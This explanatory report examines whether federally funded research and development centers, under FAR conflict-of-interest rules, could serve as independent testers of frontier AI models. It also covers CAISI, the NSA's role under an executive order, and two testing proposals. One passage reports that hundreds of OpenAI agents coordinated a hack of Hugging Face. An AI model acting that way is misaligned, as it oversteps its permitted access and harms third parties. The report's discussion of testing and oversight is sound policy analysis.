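# FFRDC independence and conflict-of-interest rules as a basis for credible AI testing

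## What a federally funded research and development center is

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is an institution that does long-term research or technical work for a US government agency. A university, nonprofit organization or company runs the center, and the agency funds, oversees and is responsible for it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the Mars rover Perseverance, is an FFRDC. So are the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The government has relied on such institutions since the Second World War.

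The centers work under rules that ordinary contractors do not face. Their staff may see government secrets and companies' trade secrets. In exchange, the centers must stay objective, avoid conflicts of interest and refrain from using what they learn to compete with industry. This combination of access and restrictions has made them candidates for a newer job, testing advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Testers sometimes need more access to a model than its developer gives customers, and developers hesitate to give it to anyone who might leak or exploit what they see. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new center whose work would include evaluating AI models. Whether developers and the public would trust such a center depends in large part on what the rules require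 and whom they bind.

### Sponsors, operators and kinds of center

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government contracting, sets the basic policy on federally funded research and development centers. A center exists to meet a special long-term need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. Its *sponsor* is the executive agency that funds, manages and monitors it and is "responsible for the overall use" of it. Several agencies can share a center if one of them agrees to act as the primary sponsor. Anyone else who pays the center for specific work, inside or outside the government, is a *nonsponsor*.

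The *operator* is the organization that runs the center. It can be a university or a group of universities, a nonprofit, or an industrial firm. A center can be a freestanding organization or an "identifiable separate operating unit" of a larger parent. The nonprofit MITRE, for example, runs one center for the Department of Homeland Security and another for the Commerce Department. The FAR leaves the sponsor and the operator to agree in writing on who owns the center's buildings and equipment, so that both know who keeps what if the relationship ends.

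Centers fall into three broad kinds, according to what they produce:

- A **study center** produces analysis and advice. The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center does this for the Department of Homeland Security.
- A **systems-engineering center** helps an agency design complicated systems and make their parts work together. The same department's example is the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute, which it selected MITRE to operate in 2009.
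- A **laboratory** does research and often builds things. Caltech manages the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA.

The Perseverance Mars rover shows how a sponsor and a laboratory divide the work. In 2011, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended that NASA begin a mission to bring back samples from Mars. NASA decided to launch a new rover, then assigned the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to build it and manage its operations.

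The National Science Foundation keeps the government's master list of centers. The Federation of American Scientists counts more than two dozen that the departments of Energy and Defense together draw on. Homeland Security has two. Commerce has one, a cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and it is the fourth smallest of all the centers. The Software Engineering Institute, which works for the Defense Department, is larger, with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

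### Special access and four duties

FAR 35.017 gives a center access to government and supplier data, "including sensitive and proprietary data," and to employees, equipment and property, "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship." Proprietary data is information a company owns and keeps secret for commercial reasons. An ordinary contractor sees what it needs for its own contract, but a center advising an agency on which of several companies' designs to buy may need to see every design.

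With the access come four duties. A center must:

1. behave as its special standing with the government demands;
2. serve the public interest, working with "objectivity and independence";
3. have no organizational conflicts of interest, meaning situations in which an organization's other activities or ties could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage;
4. disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor.

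The list of duties is short, and much of it is loosely worded. Section 35.017 defines "sponsor" and "nonsponsor" but does not define objectivity or independence, so their practical meaning depends on other rules and on each sponsor's agreement and oversight. The section requires a center to disclose its affairs to its sponsor but not to the public.

It is "not the Government's intent" that a center use its privileged information or access to facilities to compete with the private sector. A center may still work for others under the Economy Act, which lets federal agencies buy services through one another, or under other applicable laws, if private firms do not already offer the work.

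The same section encourages long relationships between agencies and their centers, on the reasoning that continuity attracts good staff and that staff who stay for years learn the sponsor's needs and can respond quickly. Long relationships are also meant to help a center stay objective and independent. That is open to doubt, since a center that depends on one agency for decades has an obvious reason to please it.

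### The sponsoring agreement and its renewal

When an agency sets up a center, the two sides put their relationship in a written *sponsoring agreement*, which fixes the center's mission and limits. It can be part of a larger contract or a document of its own, but the sponsor must label it as a sponsoring agreement. The law firm Schwabe set the long-standing text of these provisions beside a 2025 rewrite in Schwabe's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), and the two versions agree on the main contents. Either the agreement or the agency's own policies must:

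- define the center's purpose;
- provide for an orderly end to the relationship, including who gets the assets;
- set out a plan for any earnings the center retains;
- forbid the center to compete with other organizations for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC;
- settle whether the center may take nonsponsor work, from whom, and by what procedure.

The bar on bidding for contracts applies only to the center. Its parent organization and the parent's other subsidiaries may still bid through their other operations.

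A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years. The sponsor can renew it any number of times, for up to five years at a time, but must carry out a comprehensive review before each renewal. Reviewers assess whether the agency still needs the center and how much, whether someone else could meet that need, and how well the center has performed, including its ability to stay objective, independent, up to date and quick to respond. They also check that its managers control costs, that the original grounds for creating the center still hold, and that the agreement complies with the FAR. The head of the agency then decides whether to continue. If the agency withdraws, other agencies that use the center can take over as sponsor, and if none does, the center closes.

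On paper this is a serious check, because the sponsor must examine the center's objectivity at least every five years. But the sponsor is examining its own center, and an agency that has come to rely on the center's staff, or that likes the answers it gets, has little reason to look hard for alternatives. The Federation of American Scientists, which favors creating a new center, acknowledges earlier concerns about how openly agencies conduct these renewals and how well they weigh the alternatives.

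To start a center, the sponsor must verify that no existing source can do the job effectively, publish a notice inviting comments at least 90 days before it issues the contract (unless a law requires the center), and notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It must also make sure that the government has enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work. That could be hard for AI, because the government struggles to match what companies pay researchers. If the center will operate on Defense Department money, Congress also requires the agency to send it a report on the center's purpose and then wait 60 days. The process has recently taken a year to a year and a half. Commerce first gave notice of its cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE in September 2014, about 17 months later.

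### The Energy Department's own rules

The Energy Department's laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley, also work under the department's supplement to the FAR. Under that supplement, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Sponsoring agreements*, the contract itself serves as the sponsoring agreement, and its statement of work defines the laboratory's mission.

The contract also includes a standard clause on the laboratory's status as an FFRDC. In CustomsMobile's text of the clause, the contractor "shall not" use privileged information or access to government facilities to compete with the private sector. A departmental order specifies the restricted activities. A laboratory may accept nonsponsor work unless its contract provides otherwise, but only the department's contracting officer, the official with authority to commit the government, can add that work to the contract. An AI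 company that wanted one of these laboratories to test its model would therefore need a federal official's agreement.

### Three versions of the text

The FAR's rules on the centers now exist in three versions with different legal standing. The codified version, section 35.017 and its subsections, is in the Code of Federal Regulations. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a simpler FAR, and the council of agencies that maintains the rulebook began rewriting it part by part. The council posted its new texts online without publishing them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. According to the National Law Review, each agency then had 30 days to adopt a text by "class deviation," a standing instruction to its staff to depart from the codified FAR.

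The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, adopted the new text on the centers in July 2025. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 35*, its senior procurement executive, Koses (2025), told contracting staff they "must follow" the new text instead of the codified one until the agency rescinds the instruction or the council writes the text into the FAR. The Department of Energy posted the same text in August as *RFO Part 35 Model Text* (2025).

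Koses described the policies on the centers as "retained with plain language improvements." That is mostly fair. The four duties, the five-year limit and the renewal review all survive in the 2025 text, *FAR Overhaul*. A line-by-line comparison with the codified version does turn up a few changes of substance:

| Subject | Codified text | 2025 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using privileged access to compete with industry | "not the Government's intent" | centers "must not" do it |
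| Outside work that the policy section expressly permits | work for anyone "other than the sponsoring agency" | work for "agencies other than its sponsor" |
| Examples of outside clients an agreement may allow | include for-profit organizations | stop at nonprofits |
| Who must keep nonsponsor work within the center's mission | the sponsor | nobody named |

The first change helps the case for trusting the centers because it turns a statement of government intent into a prohibition. It adds little for Energy Department laboratories, because their contracts already contained a prohibition.

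The second and third changes affect who could pay for AI testing. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are mostly for-profit businesses, and the codified text clearly provided for work for such clients. The 2025 text does not exclude them, since it still defines a nonsponsor as any organization "in or outside of the Federal Government" and its list of clients gives only examples. But a company that wanted to pay a center directly would have a weaker textual argument than before, so it would be safer for a federal agency to pay.

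The third version is a proposed rule, which the council published on September 18, 2026 and opened for comment until October 19. It covers Parts 16, 17 and 35 of the FAR, and Part 35 contains the provisions on the centers. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, the council gave no date for a final rule, though the short comment period suggests that it plans to move quickly. Wiley's running guide to the overhaul, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), lists only proposals as of its newest entry, dated September 25. The firm expects a last set of notices before the end of 2026.

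Proposed rules are not binding, so the 2025 text still governs wherever an agency has adopted it, which according to Wiley is virtually everywhere. The White House budget office presented the first batch of proposals as a way to write the 2025 reforms into the FAR (OMB, 2026), which would make the stronger ban on competing permanent. But Wiley cautions that the proposals go further than the 2025 texts, so the exact wording could still change.

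The center's contract matters more than the state of the rulemaking to a company deciding whether to share secrets. The FAR mainly governs what agency staff put in their agreements, and an agency can withdraw a class deviation. But a promise in the contract holds until the parties change it or the contract ends.

### Model weights

An AI developer's most sensitive secret is usually its model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Creating a model on an industrial scale can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, the Federation of American Scientists estimates, but copying the weights is no harder than copying any other large file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without paying its developer, search it for weaknesses, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall a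 copy of the weights the way it can change a password or cut off a customer's account.

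## Who tests frontier AI now, and the argument for using these centers

The companies that build frontier models do most of the testing themselves. Their staff have the weights, know how the models were trained and can start testing long before release, but their employer loses money when a bad result delays a launch. This arrangement came under more pressure in 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Federation of American Scientists describes the incident in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which also reports a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for independent evaluators to work inside the labs.

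Outsiders test models too. Each of them depends on someone for money, for access to the models or for both.

### Testers that developers hire or invite

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. On December 3, the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day, each will form an internal safety team and announce how it plans to keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum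 internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company will also hire its own auditor, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to go easy on the client, even if nobody asks for a favorable report.

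To address this problem, Garcia and Siegel Singh proposed a federal clearinghouse in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). It would accredit auditors, collect fees from the companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job, so companies would still pay for audits but would no longer choose who does them. They wrote that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors the companies select. That is too strong, because federal agencies also test models. But those agencies now publish so little that the public sees mainly what the companies release.

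Nonprofit testers avoid some of this dependence. The best known is METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own. METR is funded by donations and says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. But it can test an unreleased model only if the developer grants access. In 2025, OpenAI shared sensitive information about GPT-5 with METR on the condition that OpenAI's legal and communications staff review and approve METR's report before publication. To its credit, METR disclosed this condition, but readers cannot know what the report would have contained without it.

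### CAISI

The federal government's civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI is a government office, not an FFRDC.

Its access to models has come from voluntary agreements. Earlier agreements let NIST examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

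CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the United Kingdom gives its counterpart, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

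Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved as well, and that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, so the account rests on their word. Critics fear that the administration could soften or bury findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could be right, since CAISI could gain influence while its published findings become less believable.

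CAISI also works with commercial firms. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, its first benchmark under a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and DualChem is meant to help federal agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Meta, itself a frontier developer, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. Meta's stake shows how hard it is to find expert testers with no ties to the companies whose models they test, though it isn't evidence that anything is wrong with DualChem.

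### The NSA and Executive Order 14409

The most powerful government tester is now the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency. Its role comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to set up a testing system: Treasury; Defense (which the order calls the Department of War), acting through the NSA's director; and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. NIST had only a consulting role.

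The three departments had to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." They also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could submit models. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting the White House's cyber and science officials and CISA, so the NSA both helps to write the test and judges the results.

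Designation affects a developer's release schedule because the framework asks the developer of a covered model to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order requires "appropriate" protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, along with safeguards against hackers and disloyal insiders, but it leaves the details to the framework. Under its closing section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a developer would need a separate agreement or some other law to hold the government to those protections.

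The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company deciding whether to volunteer its next model will presumably consider this. The Congressional Research Service also listed practical gaps in the order, which does not define a covered frontier model and relies on existing funds. The government will not see the models of major developers that decline to take part, and federal systems that accumulate sensitive details about many participating companies' models would be an attractive target for attackers.

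Outsiders know little about how the framework operates. The White House finished it on schedule by August 1 but would not comment on whether it would publish it (Semafor, *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not seen the details before the White House briefed companies. Later that month, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

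There are good reasons to classify a test of hacking ability. A published version would show attackers which skills the government fears most, and developers could train their models on the questions. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, because publishing who does the testing, under what terms and with what safeguards for developers would not reveal any test questions.

### The first proposal: Defense Department centers as assessors

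In October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposed bringing FFRDCs into this system, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu objects mainly to the NSA's double role. If the agency that helps set the standard also applies it, no one outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It could needlessly delay a developer by designating a harmless model, or miss a dangerous one and let it be released without safeguards.

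Liu also thinks the double role discourages developers from volunteering. Developers cannot examine the benchmarks, which are classified, and because the checking is internal, they cannot tell whether the government treats their competitors the same way. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate," but leaves that judgment to the agencies.

Liu's answer is for the Defense Department to assign the testing to FFRDCs that it already sponsors. The memo names four:

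- the National Security Engineering Center, which MITRE operates;
- the Center for Communications and Computing, part of the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses;
- Lincoln Laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology;
- the Software Engineering Institute, at Carnegie Mellon University.

All four already do classified work in cybersecurity or AI and have secure facilities. The Software Engineering Institute has also done similar work, helping the Defense Department develop a cybersecurity certification for defense contractors, including the standards for assessing them.

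The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies in the executive order develop the classified benchmarks that define a covered frontier model.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department issues a task order to a suitable center, and the developer gives the center access to the model under confidentiality and cybersecurity protections.
3. The center tests the model against the benchmarks in an isolated computing environment. It might test whether the model can find and exploit security flaws, and whether its safeguards survive repeated attempts to get around them. The center keeps full logs.
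4. The center sends a classified report to its sponsoring agency. For each standard, it finds that the model "exceeds threshold," "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined." The report also covers the center's methods and the model's limitations.
5. The NSA's director uses the report and the benchmarks to decide whether to designate the model.

The "undetermined" finding is sensible. A test may fail to draw out a dangerous ability only because the testers didn't find the right way to ask, so a center limited to pass or fail would sometimes have to guess.

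Liu models this division of labor on FedRAMP, the federal program for approving commercial cloud services. Accredited outside assessors examine a cloud company's security and write a report, and a federal agency then decides whether to accept the risk. Cloud companies hire and pay their FedRAMP assessors, but under Liu's plan the Defense Department would pay, so the tester's client would not be a developer.

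Liu suggests planning for roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year, to cover facilities, initial hiring and computing, and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. If the full sum is unavailable, the department could start with a one-year pilot. The centers would conduct 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, which comes to something like $1 million to $3 million per evaluation once the program is running. Even the low end of the annual budget is twice CAISI's entire budget.

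The plan must also fit under Congress's cap on the staff-years the Defense Department can buy from its FFRDCs, currently 6,053. The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates that testing would need 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1 percent of the cap. Evaluations would take 20 to 30, building secure infrastructure 12 to 18 and writing reports 6 to 10. Liu calls the estimate very general because the department does not publish how many staff-years each center gets.

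Liu argues against simply expanding CAISI because it lacks the staff to run enough evaluations within 30 days and is not one of the national security agencies that the order puts in charge. The order's deadline is looser than Liu assumes, since the 30 days apply to models that the NSA has already designated and the order sets no time limit for designation. Speed still matters because, in practice, developers won't wait long.

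Liu concedes that FFRDCs "are not perfectly insulated." The Defense Department would sponsor the testers and receive their reports, and it also contains the NSA, whose director would make the decision. Liu argues that the conflict would still shrink because a different office would produce the evidence. That seems right, since a director who ignored a finding would have to do so despite a written record. But the record would be classified, so only people with clearances could use it to check the director, and the public would have no more to read than it does now.

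Two other claims in Liu's memo need more support. Liu says developers cannot fund the centers because sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, but each agreement sets its own limits on that work. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, has also criticized weak oversight, noncompetitive contracts and expanding missions at FFRDCs. Liu treats these as problems of governance and cost that do not much affect the quality of the centers' work, but weak oversight would keep anyone from noticing if a center's objectivity slipped.

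### The second proposal: a new center at the Commerce Department

The federation's other proposal is the new Commerce Department center, which it calls the National AI Laboratory. Its work would be much broader than the NSA's cyber tests. The laboratory would develop ways to measure what AI models can do, turn those methods into standards, look for security flaws in American and foreign models, and advise on export controls. Some of its security work would address attacks that extract dangerous information from a model, for example about biological weapons, whereas Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities.

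The main argument for a new center is that it could hire researchers more easily than a government office can. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. An FFRDC can pay more than a government office. The Federation of American Scientists also expects the center to attract researchers who want to publish and who find company agendas too confining. The freedom to publish would matter to the public as well, and it is the clearest difference between this proposal and Liu's, which includes classified reports.

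The laboratory could come in two sizes:

| | Prototype | Full laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge | National AI Laboratory |
| Staff | dozens of researchers and support staff | about 700 at the institution used for comparison |
| Annual cost | a few tens of millions of dollars | about $130 million at the institution used for comparison |
| Scope | part of the department's AI work | the full range, including a lead in international standards |

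Those figures indicate the scale of the full laboratory and are not a budget, because they come from a comparison with the Software Engineering Institute. Testing is much cheaper than building models. The laboratory would work mostly on models that others have already trained, and its computing would cost millions of dollars a year.

The federation's plan is weakest on speed, though the federation wants the laboratory running within two years. If Commerce announced the laboratory now and it took roughly 18 months, as recent FFRDCs have, it would open in the middle of 2028. Liu's plan could start much sooner because the centers and their contracts already exist. The federation argues that existing centers cannot do the whole job, and cites the Software Engineering Institute, whose AI work focuses on defense. The two proposals are compatible on this point, since a center suited to classified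 cyber testing may not be suited to broad evaluation of commercial models.

Commerce would also need the expertise to judge the laboratory's work, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes that CAISI supply it. CAISI has $10 million a year and no permanent director, and the laboratory could be 13 times its size. The federation also recommends expanding CAISI. Without that expansion, the government would have trouble judging whether the laboratory's findings were sound.

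### Two kinds of trust

Both proposals depend on trust, but developers and the public need to trust a tester for different reasons.

A developer needs to know that the tester will keep its secrets safe and judge its models fairly. A leak of the weights would be permanent, and a wrong finding that a model is dangerous could lose the developer weeks of sales and damage its reputation. Fairness also includes equal treatment, since a strict test hurts a company much more if its competitors get an easier one. These worries matter a great deal in a voluntary system because a dissatisfied developer can refuse to take part or give the tester too little access.

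The public needs to know that a finding is honest. Most people cannot rerun a test or judge its methods, so they have to ask whether the tester had a reason to distort the result and whether anyone could have made it do so. Developers might like a tester that never embarrasses companies, but it would be useless to everyone else. A tester that published everything might satisfy the public but drive developers away.

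Support or access from an AI company doesn't guarantee that a tester is independent. OpenAI urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support in the same year that CAISI stopped publishing and critics began to doubt its independence. For its GPT-5 report, METR got to see more of OpenAI's sensitive information and in exchange gave the company a say over what it published.

The two kinds of trust also overlap, because a tester with no reason to favor anyone is more likely to be both fair to the developer and honest with the public. This overlap makes FFRDCs attractive, since the same body of rules covers both a center's objectivity and its handling of secrets.

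### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for letting an FFRDC test frontier models has five premises:

1. The center has no stake in the finding. Its sponsor pays it, and it earns the same whether a model passes or fails.
2. The center's other ties do not bias it. Its operator, its operator's other businesses and funders, and its staff have no relationships that would lead it to favor or punish a particular developer.
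3. The center will not use a developer's secrets to compete. It will not build a rival product with them, help anyone else to do so, or use them to win federal contracts.
4. The center may lawfully receive a developer's secrets and must protect them. Some law or contract allows the developer to share them, and binds the center to keep them confidential and use them only for the test.
5. The center can keep model weights physically and digitally secure. Its buildings, computers and staff procedures can withstand the thieves and spies who would want a copy.

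If all five are true, a frontier developer can give a center its weights and trade secrets and expect fair treatment, and the public can believe what the center reports about the model.

The premise about the center's stake concerns the test itself, while the premise about its ties concerns its other relationships. A center could receive the same fee for every result and still belong to a university that takes research money from one of the companies the center tests. A duty to protect secrets is also different from the ability to protect them. A center could be bound by a strict contract it intends to honor and still lose a model's weights to a foreign intelligence service.

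Neither proposal makes the whole argument. Liu relies mostly on the centers' funding, their secure facilities and the limits on their outside work. The proposal for a Commerce laboratory describes FFRDCs as independent of commercial interests and lists freedom from conflicts of interest among the FAR's requirements. Both give the least attention to the premise about other ties, although it depends on facts about each operator that no general rule can settle in advance.

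## Objectivity and independence: from industry, and from the sponsor

The first premise of the argument is that a center has no stake in its findings, because its sponsor pays it the same amount whether a model passes or fails. The closest requirement in the FAR is the duty to operate "with objectivity and independence," terms that section 35.017, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, does not define.

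Objectivity is easier to define than independence. According to *Federal Research* (2008), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review, the Defense Department's conflict-of-interest policy for its centers links objectivity to the ability to give "impartial, technically sound" advice. An objective tester would report the same result for a model no matter who built it or who wanted it on the market.

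Independence is harder to define because it depends on who might interfere. An AI testing center could face pressure from the developer, its own sponsor, or the political leaders above the sponsor.

The rules protect an FFRDC's independence from AI developers fairly well. The federal government funds the center, the center's contract bars conflicts of interest, and the center may not compete with the companies whose secrets it sees. A developer that dislikes a result can't cut the center's funding. The developer can stop volunteering models, and some centers' parent organizations take industry money for other work, but neither gives a developer direct control over a finding.

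Because the sponsor funds and manages the center, the FAR's call for independence can mean at most that the sponsor chooses the question and the center's staff choose the methods and reach the answer. The Federation of American Scientists cites a paper by the Institute for Defense Analyses in which a panel of experts took a similar view, that the best sponsors set only "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratories. The institute runs FFRDCs, so it has an interest in sponsors keeping their distance, but the standard is sensible. No rule makes a sponsor follow it. Section 35.017 provides only that the relationship "should be of a type to encourage" a center to stay objective and independent.

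Section 35.017 has no provision about political leaders. The head of the sponsoring agency, who decides whether to renew the center's agreement, usually answers to the president. The White House, which reportedly asked CAISI officials for informal reports, could make similar requests of a sponsor. But a center has one advantage over a government office such as CAISI. Its scientists work for the operator, so the sponsor can't directly fire them.

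### The sponsor's levers

The 2008 GAO review covered eight centers sponsored by the departments of Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security. GAO chose them for variety, so they aren't a statistically representative sample, but the review describes in detail how sponsors exert control over their centers.

The government reimburses a center's costs whatever the center finds, which supports its independence. But most centers have no guaranteed annual budget. They receive money project by project from the offices that want their work, and Defense officials told GAO that 97 percent of their centers' funding came this way. A sponsor that dislikes a finding can therefore send the center fewer projects the next year without canceling any.

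Some operators also earn a fee on top of their costs, and departments handle fees differently. The Defense Department generally pays no award or incentive fees, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology receives no fee at all for running Lincoln Laboratory. The Energy Department pays some operators for performance and can lengthen a contract as a reward. The company that ran Sandia National Laboratories earned about $23.2 million in fixed and incentive fees in fiscal 2007 and had gained 10 extra years on its contract. These rewards don't depend on whether a particular test passes or fails. But the sponsor decides what counts as good performance, so an AI testing center would be better off with a fixed fee or none.

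**Choice of tasks** gives the sponsor subtler influence. Defense, Energy and Homeland Security approve a research plan for each center every year, and all four departments review individual projects. At Lincoln Laboratory, the committee that approves the plan includes representatives of the military services that use the laboratory's work. The reviews usefully keep centers within their missions, but they also mean a center can't decide on its own to test a model, or to extend a test of hacking skills to biological weapons because its staff noticed something worrying.

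A center's freedom to publish also depends on its sponsor. Section 35.017 gives centers no right to publish, so the sponsoring agreement would have to grant the freedom that the Federation of American Scientists expects researchers at a Commerce Department center to have. A national security sponsor can also classify a report, which would make it a crime for the center's staff to release it.

Renewal and termination are the sponsor's most drastic means of control and probably the least useful. The sponsor can close a center, or keep it and hire a new operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) reports that the number of centers fell from 74 in fiscal 1969 to 34 in fiscal 1982, so agencies do end these relationships. But the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. By 2008 the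 Energy Department had opened 13 of its 16 laboratory contracts to competition, but the incumbent won or joined the winning group in 10 of them. The Defense Department still awarded its contracts without competition.

An operator thus has little reason to expect to lose the whole center over one unwelcome report. The sponsor can more easily send its next project elsewhere, which leaves no formal decision for anyone to challenge.

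### Whether steady money protects candor

Defenders of the system would answer that the long relationship makes candor possible. An ordinary contractor has to keep winning new work, so it has a reason to please each client. A center with decades of work ahead of it is freer to deliver bad news, and a nonprofit operator has no shareholders who would suffer from it. The Congressional Research Service lists "independent and objective" advice among the benefits that the relationship "is presumed to" bring. This benefit remains a presumption because only the sponsor's own renewal reviews test for it.

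The argument has some merit, because the sponsor often depends on its centers as much as they depend on it. From fiscal 2008 to 2012, 30 centers sponsored by Energy, Defense and the National Science Foundation received nearly $84 billion, according to GAO's *Federally Funded Research Centers* (2014). The Energy Department's 16 centers received about 79 percent of that money, and the department committed about 34 percent of its budget to them, so it can't abandon them over one embarrassing report.

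But this protects the laboratory more than any one team inside it. The testing in Liu's plan would be a tiny share of the work the Defense Department buys from its centers, and a sponsor could move it elsewhere without disrupting the rest. A small new center at the Commerce Department would have even less bargaining power, at least until the department came to rely on it. Nonprofit status weakens the profit motive, but a nonprofit still has an interest in renewing its contract and paying its staff.

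GAO's reviews can't settle whether centers soften findings to please their sponsors, because GAO was studying how agencies manage the centers. The 2008 review covered contracts, costs, approval of work and conflicts of interest, and the 2014 review covered pay and agencies' reviews of performance. GAO's most relevant criticism in 2008 was that Homeland Security and Health and Human Services had no specific rules on the personal conflicts of their centers' employees, such as gifts, outside jobs and investments. The Defense Department had tightened its policy in January 2007, after the president of one of its centers resigned over a perceived conflict. The department's centers must now collect annual financial statements from staff who can influence findings that might affect outside interests.

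Those safeguards deal with outside interests, and GAO described no similar procedure for recording a sponsor's request to change a finding. In a later review covered by MeriTalk, GAO also found that the Pentagon office that oversees the centers received their comprehensive reviews but had no guaranteed access to their annual data.

### The missile-defense review

A dispute that began in the 1990s offers better evidence, because the officials involved treated FFRDC status itself as proof of independence.

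In June 1997 the Defense Department flew a Boeing infrared sensor in space to observe a mock warhead and nine decoys. The sensor was a candidate for an interceptor that would destroy enemy warheads in flight. TRW, a subcontractor, had written software to tell warheads from decoys. After the flight, TRW ran the software on the flight data and reported that it had picked out the mock warhead.

Nira Schwartz, an engineer TRW had fired in 1996, was already suing the company under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims. She first accused TRW of hiding the failure of a planned software addition, and later also of misrepresenting the flight test. The Justice Department had to decide whether to join the suit.

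Nichols Research, a contractor that helped the government oversee Boeing's work, had already tested the software on simulated data and found that it succeeded in 45 of 48 cases. A Defense Department criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective. The missile-defense program office then turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing advisory group of scientists from FFRDCs. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), the group's director, not the program office, chose the centers. Five scientists did the review: two from Lincoln Laboratory, two from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Aerospace Corporation.

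The team reported in January 1999 that the software was well designed and worked properly, though it needed some changes. Its own test on the flight data produced essentially the same results as TRW's. It also reported that a module meant to fill gaps in the signal could make performance worse, and that the software was unlikely to work well without accurate advance knowledge of what the warhead and decoys would look like. The team still predicted success in an upcoming intercept test if the targets behaved as expected. In March 1999 the Justice Department declined to join the suit, relying mainly on the reports by the team and Nichols.

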